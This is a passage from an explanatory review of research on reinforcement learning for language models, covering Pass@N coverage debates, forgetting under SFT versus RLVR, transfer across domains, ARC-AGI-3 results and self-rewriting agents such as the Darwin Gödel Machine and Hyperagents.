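Spurious rewards suggest a more general possibility, which is that RLVR teaches a model nothing new and only makes it more likely to do what it could already do. Researchers usually test this with *Pass@N*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $N$ attempts. If a model's chance of solving a problem in one attempt is $p$, its chance of solving it within $N$ attempts is

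$$1 - (1-p)^N.$$

Pass@1 is therefore ordinary accuracy. At large $N$, a problem the model rarely solves counts almost as much as one it usually solves, so Pass@N measures how many problems the model can solve at all, often called its coverage.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models solved more problems when given one or a few attempts, but the original models solved more when both had many. The original models could already produce the lines of reasoning that the trained models used. Yue, Chen and colleagues concluded that the original model sets the limit on what RLVR can achieve. Training a model to imitate a stronger one, by contrast, could add new patterns of reasoning.

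Accuracy can rise while coverage falls. Suppose a test has two problems, and the original model solves the first 40% of the time and the second 1% of the time. Its Pass@1 is 20.5%, and with 1,024 attempts it almost certainly solves both. If training raises the first rate to 90% and lowers the second to zero, Pass@1 more than doubles to 45%, but coverage falls to 50%.

However, high coverage can come from guessing as well as ability. GPQA-Diamond is a multiple-choice test with four options, so random guessing would get 99% of the questions right at least once in 16 tries. When Cheng and colleagues gave their models 16 attempts, Qwen's coverage on this test was 91% before mathematics training and 84% after. The drop may only mean that the trained model gives the same answer more consistently, including when it is wrong. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so lucky guesses are also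 possible over 1,024 attempts. Wen and colleagues (2026) found that comparisons of coverage can change if graders check the reasoning as well as the final answer.

The best-known reply to Yue and colleagues is ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning), by Liu and colleagues (2025). According to the GURU study, Liu and colleagues found that much longer training can produce strategies that the original model doesn't find even in a very large number of attempts, especially where that model was weak. On this view, the earlier experiments stopped training too soon.

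The GURU study found that the effect of training depends on the model and the test. On AIME 2024, the original 7-billion-weight model caught up with the trained one at 64 attempts, much as Yue and colleagues would predict, but the original 32-billion-weight model never caught up. On zebra puzzles, training expanded the coverage of both. Making the model's choice of words more random recovered some of the lost coverage, so part of the loss comes from how people sample from the model rather than from the model itself.

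Cheng and colleagues ran the most attempts on the models they had trained only on mathematics, and the results were again mixed.

| Test and model | Pass@1 before | Pass@1 after | Pass@1024 before | Pass@1024 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500, Qwen | 73.0 | 87.1 | 97.8 | 96.6 |
| AIME 2024, Qwen | 15.7 | 33.5 | 90.0 | 83.3 |
| AIME 2025, Qwen | 12.0 | 24.0 | 76.7 | 83.3 |
| AIME 2025, Gemma | 18.1 | 20.5 | 66.7 | 60.0 |
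| BoxNet, Qwen | 3.8 | 9.9 | 34.0 | 51.0 |
| BoxNet, Gemma | 9.1 | 7.3 | 16.0 | 30.0 |

The AIME results can't support either side, because the changes are so small that they could easily be due to chance. Each year's test has only 30 questions, and each change in Qwen's coverage comes from two of them. On AIME 2024, the original model solved one of those questions three times in 1,024 attempts and the other once, while the trained model solved neither.

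BoxNet, a set of planning puzzles in which a solver moves coloured boxes to their targets, is more informative. Neither model had trained on it. After mathematics training, Qwen solved 51 of the 100 puzzles at least once, up from 34. Gemma went from 16 to 30, but its accuracy fell because it solved the easier puzzles less often. On one puzzle, Gemma failed all 1,024 attempts before training and succeeded 749 times afterwards.

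Whether that counts as a new ability depends partly on definitions. A language model gives every possible text some probability, however small, so training can't make it produce something that was impossible before. A run of 1,024 failures shows only that the original chance of success on each attempt was probably below 0.3%. But a solver that succeeds three times out of four is far more useful than one that might succeed once in several hundred attempts, or never in practice. What a solver can do in a realistic number of attempts is therefore a better measure of improvement than whether it had any chance of success before training.

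### From puzzles to hard mathematics

In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (May 2026), Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues reversed the usual direction of transfer by training a model on four kinds of logic puzzle and testing it on mathematics. They used the 7-billion-weight version of OLMo 3, whose developers have published its training data. The model had learned mathematics in its earlier training, but the new training contained none.

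Training began with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on correct puzzle solutions written by a DeepSeek model, because the original model almost never solved a puzzle and so would have earned almost no rewards. Reinforcement learning followed, in two versions. One rewarded only solving the puzzle, with some credit for partial solutions. The other added a bonus for correct solutions that were unusual. How unusual a solution was depended on the 100 words or word fragments in it to which a frozen copy of the SFT model assigned the lowest probability. The bonus was larger if the solution was more unusual than other correct solutions to the same puzzle.

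| Model | OlymMATH-Hard, Pass@1 | OlymMATH-Hard, Pass@32 | AIME 2025, Pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.5 | 16.0 | 9.4 |
| After SFT on puzzles | 2.7 | 23.0 | 27.0 |
| After plain reinforcement learning | 2.8 | 29.0 | 29.6 |
| After reinforcement learning with the bonus | 3.2 | 36.0 | 28.5 |

OlymMATH-Hard has 100 olympiad-level problems. Training on puzzles raised the number the model could solve within 32 attempts from 16 to 36, although it still solved very few on the first attempt. The gain is hard to explain by answer format alone, because both versions of reinforcement learning started from the same SFT model and improved on its results.

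Reinforcement learning did not produce all of the improvement. On AIME 2025 nearly all of it came from SFT, so the model improved there mostly by imitating how DeepSeek reasons about puzzles. This agrees with the claim by Yue and colleagues that a teacher can supply something new. Maniparambil and colleagues also report the bonus version at the point in training where its mathematics score peaked. They appear to have chosen that point using the test itself, so the figure of 36% is probably a little high. They also trained only one original model.

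To find out what had changed, they used a classifier to sort the model's reasoning into steps such as computing, checking, proposing a hypothesis and backtracking. On OlymMATH-Hard, the original model hardly ever proposed a hypothesis or backtracked. SFT on puzzles introduced both habits. Plain reinforcement learning then doubled the length of the model's unbroken runs of computing and checking, but cut hypotheses by 70% and backtracking by 80%. The model's first approach to the training puzzles was increasingly likely to work, so training gave little reward for being able to abandon it. That ability matters more in hard mathematics, where the first approach is more likely to fail.

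The bonus restored backtracking to its earlier level and brought back more than half of the hypotheses. That may be why this version solved more problems, but the evidence is weak. On the 16 problems that only the bonus version solved, the classifier found the relevant patterns of backtracking and hypothesising in just 3 of its 24 successful attempts, so something else must explain the other 21.

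### Choosing a strategy and carrying it out

Cheng and colleagues also found that training narrowed the range of approaches a model takes. They had Qwen answer 240 questions 16 times each before mathematics training and 16 times each after, then had another language model group the answers by method. The average number of methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. On one programming question, eight of the original answers used binary search (repeatedly halving the range to look in), six compared every pair of numbers, and two did something else. After training, all 16 used binary search.

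About 13% of the trained model's answers used a method that didn't appear in the original model's 16 answers. These methods may not be new, because a method that the original model uses 5% of the time would be missing from 16 answers about 44% of the time.

To explain such shifts, they propose a mathematical model in which a language model first chooses a strategy $z$ for a problem $x$ and then carries it out to reach an answer $y$:

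$$\pi(z, y \mid x) = \pi(z \mid x)\,\pi(y \mid x, z).$$

Here $\pi$ stands for the probabilities with which the language model acts. Training on one set of problems changes the choice of strategy on a new problem $x'$ according to how much $x'$ resembles each training problem $x_i$. Writing $c(x', x_i)$ for the resemblance, the support for a strategy is

$$\text{support}(z) = \sum_i c(x', x_i)\,\mathbb{1}[z \text{ works on } x_i],$$

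where the last factor is 1 if the strategy works on that training problem and 0 if it doesn't. Let $S$ be the set of strategies with the most support and $M$ the set that actually work on the new problem. If $\pi_0$ gives the probabilities before training, then after full training the chance of choosing a strategy that works is

$$\frac{\pi_0(S \cap M)}{\pi_0(S)}.$$

In words, training removes every strategy outside $S$ and leaves the rest in the same proportions as before.

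Suppose the original model would choose strategies A, B and C on a new problem with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and training favours A and B equally. C drops out, and the probabilities of A and B rise to 0.625 and 0.375, which keeps their ratio at 5 to 3.

| What works on the new problem | Chance of choosing it before | Chance of choosing it after |
|---|---|---|
| only A | 0.5 | 0.625 |
| only B | 0.3 | 0.375 |
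| only C | 0.2 | 0 |
| either B or C | 0.5 | 0.375 |

The same training therefore helps with some problems and hurts with others, and the model learns no new strategy in any of the four cases. In the last case, training hurts even though it favours one of the strategies that work, because A has a larger share of the probability than before.

This can also produce the pattern that Yue and colleagues found. Suppose a test has nine problems that only A solves and one that only C solves, and the model always carries out its chosen strategy correctly. Accuracy rises from 47% to about 56%, but coverage over 100 attempts falls from nearly 100% to 90%. Coverage can also rise if training favours a previously rare strategy that many of the test problems need. An increase in coverage like the one on BoxNet therefore doesn't prove that a model has acquired a new strategy.

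These results depend on several assumptions. All problems draw on one finite list of strategies, and the features by which the language model recognises a problem don't change during training. The training problems have nothing in common, and the model can learn the answers to all of them. A near-zero penalty discourages it from moving away from its original behaviour. The result about strategies carries over to final scores only if training also doesn't change how well the model carries out a strategy on the new problem.

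C disappears completely only under the assumption that training runs to its limit. Before then, the effect is gradual. If training has made A and B 16 times more likely relative to C on a single training problem, and the new problem has a resemblance of ½ to it, A and B become only $16^{1/2} = 4$ times more likely relative to C on the new problem. The probabilities there become about 0.59, 0.35 and 0.06. C is now rare, but it would almost certainly appear in a hundred attempts. At the limit, however, B would disappear as well if A had even slightly more support.

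According to Cheng and colleagues, without the penalty the model would settle on whichever working strategy it used most often at the start. The GURU experiments had no such penalty, so this theory may not describe them well.

A bigger limitation is that the theory explains results after the fact. Nobody has measured how much a BoxNet puzzle resembles a mathematics problem, or listed the strategies that would work on it, so the theory couldn't have predicted that coverage would rise there. Because it assumes a fixed list of strategies, it also can't settle whether reinforcement learning ever creates new ones. It does show why a single narrow objective can affect models so differently, because two models that start with different preferences will end up with different preferences after identical training.

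### Forgetting under the two methods

Both methods can make a model worse at things it used to do well, which researchers call forgetting. Cheng and colleagues found much more of it after SFT. Training on mathematics solutions written by a larger Qwen model lowered Gemma's score on all 14 tests outside mathematics and Qwen's on ten of them. Qwen's score for following instructions fell from 66.2% to 22.0% after SFT, and to 59.6% after RLVR. RLVR on mathematics never lowered either model's score on any of these tests by more than 8.4 points, but it lowered scores on many of them. Both models became less accurate on two tests of safety, which cover harmful requests and when to refuse them.

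In one example of forgetting after RLVR, the request was to look up five facts about axolotls. The original Qwen model made a single correct call to a software tool. The trained model made the same call but failed to stop. It then asked for the tool's output, invented the rest of the conversation and repeated the call, so the scorer marked it wrong.

Some of the largest losses after SFT are probably of this kind. HaluEval questions take a yes or no answer, so random guessing would score about 50%. In the later study, both SFT models scored 0.0%. A model that had only forgotten facts would do better, so these models must have stopped giving answers that the scorer could read. If so, a little more training on how to present an answer might restore much of the score.

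Huan and colleagues measured how much each method changed the model's choice of words. On the instruction-following test, an SFT model's next-word probabilities moved about 15 times as far from the original model's as the RLVR model's did. When they asked for a resignation email, RLVR changed the ranking of only 14 words or word fragments in the response, while SFT changed 158. Many of those 158 were words like "Wait" and "Alternatively", which suit a long mathematical argument but not a resignation email.

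RLVR may change a model less because the model learns from its own attempts, which are already close to what it would normally write. Another reason, from the theory of strategies, is that RLVR supports every strategy that works on the training problems, while SFT supports only the ones the teacher used. In the example above, suppose that A and B both work on the training problems and the teacher always uses B. Full SFT would make the model choose B every time. On a new problem that only B solves, its chance of choosing correctly would rise from 0.3 to 1, compared with 0.375 under RLVR. On a problem that only A solves, its chance would fall from 0.5 to 0, while RLVR would have raised it to 0.625.

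SFT is thus riskier, but it sometimes gives better results. In the later study, Qwen scored 63.0% on AIME 2024 after SFT and 33.1% after RLVR, and it also scored higher in graduate-level science after SFT. The result depends on how well the teacher suits the student. Cheng and colleagues suggest that Gemma forgot more than Qwen because the teacher was a Qwen model, whose ways of solving problems differed more from Gemma's.

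However, that study's comparison of the methods is flawed because SFT used a learning rate 50 times higher than RLVR did, and larger steps could cause more forgetting whatever the model was learning from. Bai, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *How and Why LLMs Generalize*, also found that RLVR preserved a more even set of skills, and that both methods changed a similar share of the model's weights. But that share doesn't measure how far each weight moved. Their work uses models from Huan and colleagues' study and shares an author with it, so it isn't fully independent. Running both methods at several learning rates, and comparing them at equal gains in mathematics, would show how much of the difference comes from the methods themselves.

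## Does training on many narrow tasks add up to general ability?

Training a language model on mathematics alone makes it better in some other subjects and worse in others, and the pattern differs between models. Yet a company's new leading model usually scores higher than its previous one in most subjects. Either these uneven effects combine into a general improvement, or the improvement has another cause.

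### Three explanations

The simplest explanation is that companies train each skill separately. If a company adds thousands of problems in law, chemistry and spreadsheets, scores in all three will go up even if training on one doesn't improve the others. If this explanation is right, the model should do much worse on tasks unlike any it trained on, and any subject the company leaves out should fall behind.

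Alternatively, varied training may teach skills that many tasks share, such as testing a guess, noticing a mistake or keeping track of a long plan. The theorem about task diversity gives some reason to expect this. If varied training does teach these skills, gains should extend to unfamiliar tasks, and 6,000 problems from six subjects should produce a more widely capable model than 6,000 from one.

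Most of the common gain may instead come from pretraining, the initial training on a huge body of text. A model that learned more from that text starts with an advantage in almost every subject. If this explains most of the gain, scores in different subjects should rise together even before any reinforcement learning, and adding this kind of training in one more subject should do little to improve the others.

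All three explanations could be true at once. Companies often change the pretraining, the range of subjects and the amount of reinforcement learning between models, and they publish few details, so comparing two releases can't show which of them are true.

Pretraining is probably not the full explanation, though. ARC-AGI-1 is a 2019 set of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ARC Prize's paper on a later benchmark in the series, reports that models with only pretraining still did poorly on these puzzles in March 2026, after years of rapid growth in pretraining. Scores rose sharply only when models began to reason at length before answering. But the paper argues that this reasoning works only in subjects where pretraining has supplied enough knowledge, so pretraining may still limit what later training can achieve.

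### How closely scores rise together

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, combines many benchmarks into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index* puts the number of benchmarks at nearly 40. The method, which *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes, gives each model $m$ a capability $C_m$ and each benchmark $b$ a difficulty $D_b$ on the same scale. It then fits an S-shaped curve:

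$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_b (C_m - D_b)}}.$$

Here $a_b$ sets how steeply scores on the benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If $a_b$ is 0.1, a model with a capability of 150 should score about 73% on a benchmark of difficulty 140 and 27% on one of difficulty 160. Epoch can therefore compare an old model with a new one even if they were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as scores from other models link the benchmarks.

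Correlations between benchmarks are better evidence of a general ability than the index, which can't show that one exists because its formula is based on the assumption that it does. The index would give every model a number even if skill in chemistry had nothing to do with skill in programming. Epoch AI compared how 17 of the benchmarks rank models, using a measure that is 1 when two benchmarks give the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated. The median across pairs was 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for those in different categories, so a model's rank on one benchmark predicts its rank in a different field almost as well as its rank on a similar test. Squaring 0.73 gives 0.53, so for a typical pair, one ranking accounts for roughly half the variation in the other.

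Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks for the combinations of benchmark scores, or components, along which models differ most, and compares them with what random data would produce. It finds one large component, which it treats as general capability. A second is only borderline significant, and the rest look like noise. Models high on the second component are good at agentic tasks but bad at vision and perhaps mathematics. Epoch named this component "Claudiness" after Anthropic's Claude models.

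Other researchers have found different structures. According to *ADELE technical blog*, two studies of language models' scores in 2023 reached different results: Ilić found one general factor, while Burnell and colleagues found three (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling). The number probably depends on which tests and models researchers include. A single scale also works less well when it includes people as well as models. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* adds three more dimensions partly because some tests are trivial for people and hard for models.

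Even a perfect correlation would not show that training on one subject caused gains in another. Suppose a company releases five models and trains each separately on mathematics and law, with no transfer between them. The mathematics scores are 20, 35, 50, 65 and 80, and the law scores are 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70. The correlation is 1, yet if the company stopped training on law, the law scores would stop rising. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* describes a related problem in which models released years apart differ on almost any task. Tests that cover a long period with few data points will therefore show higher correlations.

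Comparing only models released in the same month would help, but a richer company might still train its model more in every subject. To find out whether training in one subject improves performance in another, researchers have to start with the same model and vary the training.

### Changing the mix of subjects

In *Transferability for General Reasoning*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama3.2-3B, on the six domains of the GURU collection, separately and together, using at most 1,000 problems from each domain. Training on tables alone raised scores on simulation problems by 14.6 percentage points, while training on mathematics alone raised them by 5.0. Training on all six domains together produced higher scores in every domain than training on any single domain, even the one being tested.

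The mixed run had up to six times as many problems to learn from, so this is weaker evidence for shared skills than it looks. A fair comparison would give both runs 6,000 problems.

The main experiment kept the set of problems the same and changed how often the model practised each domain. A program, called Transfer-Aware Curriculum (TAC), chooses the domain for each training step using two measures. One is how much the model is currently learning from the domain, which is greatest when some of its attempts at a problem succeed and others fail. The other estimates whether a step on that domain would help the rest. If $g_i$ and $g_j$ are the gradients for domains $i$ and $j$, $w$ the model's weights and $\eta$ the size of a small step on domain $i$, the loss on domain $j$ becomes approximately

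$$\ell_j(w - \eta g_i) \approx \ell_j(w) - \eta\, g_i \cdot g_j.$$

The loss on $j$ also falls if the two gradients point in similar directions, because their dot product is positive, and rises if they point in opposite directions. TAC measures how closely each domain's gradient direction matches the others' and trains more on the domains that match well. The table shows average scores over 14 tests.

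| How the training domain was chosen | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 17.8% | 22.2% |
| At random | 31.8% | 29.2% |
| By current learning only | 32.1% | 28.5% |
| By current learning and estimated transfer (TAC) | 33.9% | 31.3% |

A gain of two points over random choice is modest, but it appeared in both models over three runs each. TAC gave the models the most practice on tables and the least on mathematics, but this didn't lower their mathematics scores. On the MATH test, Qwen scored 60.1% with TAC and 59.6% with random choice, and Llama scored 46.9% and 41.9%. Yang and colleagues think models have already seen so much mathematics and code in pretraining that more practice sharpens an existing skill without helping elsewhere. That would be a problem for the many developers who rely mainly on those two subjects for reinforcement learning.

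Yang and colleagues also trained Qwen on an uneven collection of 6,000 problems, the same total as before, with 1,500 each in mathematics and science but only 500 each in simulation and tables. When domains were chosen at random, the average score fell from 31.8% to 30.8%, partly because the model had less practice at tables. The score on zebra puzzles fell from 24.9% to 12.0%, although the number of logic problems hadn't changed. It also fell with the other two ways of choosing domains. Training on tables and simulation may have helped the model with logic, but zebra scores varied a lot between runs, so the evidence is weak.

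All 14 tests belong to the six domains in the training set, so the experiment doesn't measure performance in any other domain. Even within those six, scores on some tests barely improved. On ARC-AGI puzzles, which count as logic, neither model averaged above 1.6% with any method.

DeepSeek's December 2025 report on its V3.2 model comes closer to a held-out test. An environment for training agents consists of tools, data, tasks and an automatic check of the result. DeepSeek generated about 1,800 of these environments automatically and trained one version of the model by reinforcement learning on them alone. That version improved on three tests of tool use, whereas a version trained by reinforcement learning only on coding and searching did not. This is reasonable evidence that practice with many tools carries over to unfamiliar ones. However, DeepSeek compared two kinds of training rather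 than different numbers of environments, so the result doesn't show how much the number matters. All three tests also involved using tools, so they don't show whether the improvement extends to other kinds of problems.

### ARC-AGI-3 and unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, tests models on games that its designers tried to make different from existing video games and from one another. The player sees a grid of coloured cells and acts by pressing one of a few keys or clicking a cell. The player isn't told the rules or the goal. There are 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones for testing commercial models, and 55 fully private ones for a competition. ARC Prize deliberately made the private games harder than the public ones and gave them different mechanics.

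The score rewards learning from little experience. If a good human player needs $h$ actions to finish a level and the model needs $a$, the model scores

$$\left[\min\left(1.15,\, \frac{h}{a}\right)\right]^2$$

for that level. A model that takes twice as many actions as the person therefore gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more. ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of the games, which means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. It doesn't mean that a typical person would score 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

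In March 2026, the best model on the semi-private games, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra in September. These scores are broadly comparable because each model could carry forward only what it wrote down. *ARC Prize 2026*, a December news report (Faisal, 2026), gives a score of 81.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 under the same conditions.

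The same GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with a different harness, which kept the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and summarised long histories. With that harness, it scored 96.7% even with reasoning effort set to none. OpenAI had already found that similar settings raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games. Under the official harness, Sol lost its reasoning after every action and had to work out the game again. Once the history grew long, it also lost the record of its oldest moves.

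The harness that produced 99.9% contains no information about the games, so the score is a fair measure of what the model can do with a working memory. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, accepts general settings of this kind but not harnesses made for the benchmark. Comparing 99.9% with the 0.50% from March would be misleading, though, because poor memory may have held the earlier models back too.

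The visual format may also have held them back. *DiG-bench* (2026) describes text versions of five public ARC-AGI-3 games, in which short strings replaced the grids. Gemini 3.1 Pro finished every level of all five, although it had scored 0.40% on the official test. The two results aren't directly comparable, since the public games are easier and the text versions couldn't reproduce all of the spatial logic. Still, the model could evidently work out unfamiliar rules when the board was easy to read. Part of the rise since March may therefore come from models getting better at reading grids.

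### Harnesses tuned to known games

ARC Prize also tested whether success on a few games carries over to others. It hired researchers to build harnesses using three public games, then tested the harnesses on the whole public set, which the researchers hadn't seen. On a variant of the game TR87, one harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1%. On another game, BP35, the model scored 0.0% with or without the harness.

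*ARC-AGI-3* concludes that such harnesses' performance on familiar games does not translate to unfamiliar ones. The example doesn't support so strong a claim, because the harness transferred almost perfectly to TR87, which wasn't one of the three games either, though it didn't transfer at all to another unfamiliar game. Transfer between school subjects is similarly uneven.

Scores on the public games are a poor guide to scores on the private ones. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) reports near-perfect scores on all 25 public games, but warns that the models may have seen material about those games in training. One prize-winning team in the benchmark's competition told ARC Prize (2026) that checks on public games didn't reliably predict its ranking.

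### Training for the genre

A company can prepare for the private games without seeing them. It can have a model invent thousands of similar games, check the solutions automatically and train on the successful attempts. ARC Prize believes something like this happened with its two earlier benchmarks, whether or not anyone intended it. In one test, Gemini 3 correctly matched numbers to the colours that ARC puzzles use, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours.

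If genre training explains the rise on ARC-AGI-3, gains should be smaller on other unfamiliar games. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes such a comparison using Witness, Guanghan Ning's private benchmark of interactive puzzles. Claude Opus 5 improved far less over Opus 4.8 on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. It wrote out the hidden rules of a puzzle built from common mechanics before its first move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on a puzzle that combined rules in an unusual way.

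Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that one bad game could be a fluke, since Opus 4.8 also beats Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games despite being far behind overall. Ning then clarified that Opus 5 had improved across Witness, but by much less than on ARC-AGI-3. Some of the gain was therefore general, but much of the gain on ARC-AGI-3 may have come from practice at that kind of game.

GPT-6 Astra shows a similar gap. It scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, compared with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol with the standard harness. But TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 61 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many other tests, the same as its predecessor. Astra made fewer false claims and was better at long pieces of knowledge work, but did worse on banking support, scientific programming and reasoning over long texts. One index can miss real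 progress, and Artificial Analysis replaced this version with a harder one the next day. Still, if the skills behind the jump were as general as the games are meant to require, we would expect at least a small rise in the index.

The explanation based on separate training accounts for the size of the jump on ARC-AGI-3 better than the others do. It accounts less well for models now solving nearly all of the semi-private games, because those games differ from one another and from the public ones. Practising a genre of game can apparently teach a model to work out rules it has never seen, at least within that genre.

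### Do models generalise worse than people?

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, argued in November 2025 that models generalise far worse than people. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and learns every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks today's models resemble the first. He suspects that companies choose their training environments with benchmarks in mind, which would explain why models do well on tests but make baffling mistakes in practical use.

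Sutskever concludes that people have a better way of learning than models, not just better built-in knowledge. He accepts that evolution gives people a head start in sight and movement, but not in mathematics or programming, which are too recent for evolution to have prepared us for them. People still learn these from far less practice than models need.

Patel made a related argument in an essay the following month. Companies pay for environments that teach models to use a web browser or build a financial model in a spreadsheet. He argued that this would be pointless if models were about to learn on the job as people do, since people don't practise with every program they might need before starting work. He granted that it is cheaper to teach a common tool once and share the skill among millions of copies of a model, but thought that most jobs depend heavily on skills specific to one company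 or situation, and that no supplier can build an environment for each.

Mechanize, a company that builds such environments, drew the opposite conclusion in 2025. It expected reinforcement learning to produce more general ability once companies trained models on thousands of varied environments instead of a handful. Its precedent was GPT-3. Earlier language models had needed separate training for each task, but GPT-3, after pretraining on a vast range of text, could pick up many new tasks from a few examples in its prompt. On this view, the spreadsheet exercises help build a general learner. Mechanize has an obvious interest in the argument, and pretraining is an imperfect precedent because varied text was already available on the internet, whereas someone has to build and check each environment.

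The results on ARC-AGI-3 are the best later evidence against the claim that models need much more experience than people. On 96% of levels, GPT-6 Astra, run with the harness that preserved its reasoning, used fewer actions than the median person who finished the level. ARC Prize had expected models to remain less efficient than people even after they could finish the games, but it now finds that once a leading model understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person.

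But the human testers were members of the public whom ARC Prize hadn't chosen for skill at puzzles, while Astra may have practised on many similar games. If so, the comparison is more like one between a beginner and an expert. The games are also short, with fixed rules and a definite end, so results on them can't resolve Patel's objection about learning a job over several months.

Ning expects models to improve at abstract reasoning the way they did at programming, with companies training them on one benchmark, then on the cases it missed, until they can handle most of what people ask. A model trained this way could become very useful while still learning slowly from experience, because few of its tasks would be new to it. Its slow learning would be most obvious in work that nobody had built a training environment for.

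## Does an agent that rewrites itself carry its gains to new domains?

An agent can also improve without further training, by editing its own harness and keeping the edits that help. This may produce an agent that solves new problems better, or a better way of improving agents. *FreeEvolve* (2026) distinguishes these two outcomes and lists several well-known systems for which researchers have mainly tested whether the finished agent works elsewhere.

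Agents that have rewritten themselves have often done better on new tasks. In a few experiments, an evolved improver has also worked in an unfamiliar domain, but none has yet clearly beaten an improver that people built for the same job.

### Why coding is a special case

In the Self-Taught Optimizer (2023), a short harness that rewrote itself while practising on one small programming puzzle also did better on five others. In 2025, Zhang, Hu and colleagues' Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) applied the idea to a full coding agent. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change will help. Such proofs are impractical, so the DGM tests each change instead. An agent edits a copy of its own code, the system scores the copy on programming problems, and the copy joins an archive of agents that can be edited further. After 80 rounds,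 the score on 50 training problems had risen from 14.0% to 38.0%. The score on the full benchmark, mostly problems the agents hadn't practised on, had risen from 14.2% to 30.7%.

Practice at programming problems also helps an agent edit itself, because in both cases it has to read unfamiliar code, find the cause of a failure, change the code without breaking something else, and check the result. Learning to review papers may give an agent a good checklist for judging experiments, but the checklist doesn't help it rewrite its own code.

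The DGM also can't change the hand-written step that reads the test results and tells the agent what to improve, which its designers wrote for coding. *Hyperagents* reports that the original DGM scored 0.0 in both of the other subjects its researchers tried. When they rewrote the step by hand for each subject, the scores rose to 0.590 and 0.348. Adding another agent to rewrite the step would only create a new fixed part, which would need an improver of its own.

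### Making the improver editable

*Hyperagents* avoids this regress by combining the solver and the improver in one program that can edit all of its own code. The solver is called the task agent and the improver the meta agent. The combined system, DGM-H, starts out very simple. Its task agent makes a single call to a language model and returns the response. Its meta agent receives the location of the code, the earlier test results and the number of rounds left, with an instruction to modify any part of the code. Each round has four steps:

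1. The system picks a parent from the archive.
2. The parent's meta agent edits a copy of the whole program, which may include the meta agent's own code.
3. The new agent attempts a few training tasks and goes on to the rest only if it does well enough.
4. The system adds the new agent to the archive.

Xie, Xu and Jiang (2026), in *Predict Before You Modify*, which builds on the same code, give the rule for picking parents. An agent's chance of selection is proportional to

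$$e^{-(n/8)^3} \cdot \frac{1}{1 + e^{-10(y - \bar{y})}},$$

where $y$ is its score, $\bar{y}$ is the average of the three best scores in the archive, and $n$ is the number of children it already has. An agent that scores exactly $\bar{y}$ has a weight of 0.50 with no children, but only 0.07 after ten. An agent that scores 0.2 lower and has no children has a weight of 0.12. The search therefore returns to weaker agents after trying the best ones many times, in case one of them contains an idea that pays off later.

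The language model's weights, the tasks and the scoring stay fixed, as does the rule for picking parents in the main experiments. DGM-H can therefore change how it makes improvements, but not the scoring that determines what counts as an improvement.

The researchers ran DGM-H for 100 rounds on two subjects at once. In paper review, the agent reads a research paper and predicts whether a conference accepted it. In robotics, it writes a reward function used to train a simulated four-legged robot. The robot must walk forward in the training task, but in the test task it must raise its body as high as possible, which it does best by jumping. The table gives the median test scores over five runs.

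| System | Paper review | Robotics |
|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Original DGM | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DGM adapted by people to each subject | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| DGM-H with its improver fixed | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| DGM-H without the archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Full DGM-H | 0.710 | 0.372 |

DGM-H did significantly better than the versions without an editable improver or an archive. Its lead over the DGM that people had adapted was not significant in either subject, so rewriting its own improver worked roughly as well as having human engineers adapt the system. On programming, where the original DGM already worked, DGM-H made similar gains even though none of its parts were designed for coding.

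The zeros in paper review are misleading, though. An agent that guessed whether each paper was accepted should be right about half the time, but the initial agent scored 0.0 because the scoring program couldn't read the format of its answers. According to one run's notes, an agent that accepted 94% of papers still had an accuracy of 52%. Much of the rise from 0.0 to 0.710 therefore required no skill at judging papers.

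### Moving the improver to mathematics

To test the improver separately from the solver, *Hyperagents* introduces a measure called improvement@k, or imp@k. A fixed improver starts from a solver $A$ and produces up to $k$ new solvers, each by editing $A$ or one of its descendants. The one with the best validation score is $A_{\text{best}}$, and

$$\text{imp@}k = \text{score}(A_{\text{best}}) - \text{score}(A),$$

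with both scores measured on held-out tasks. The improver can't change during the test, so the measure captures the ability it already has.

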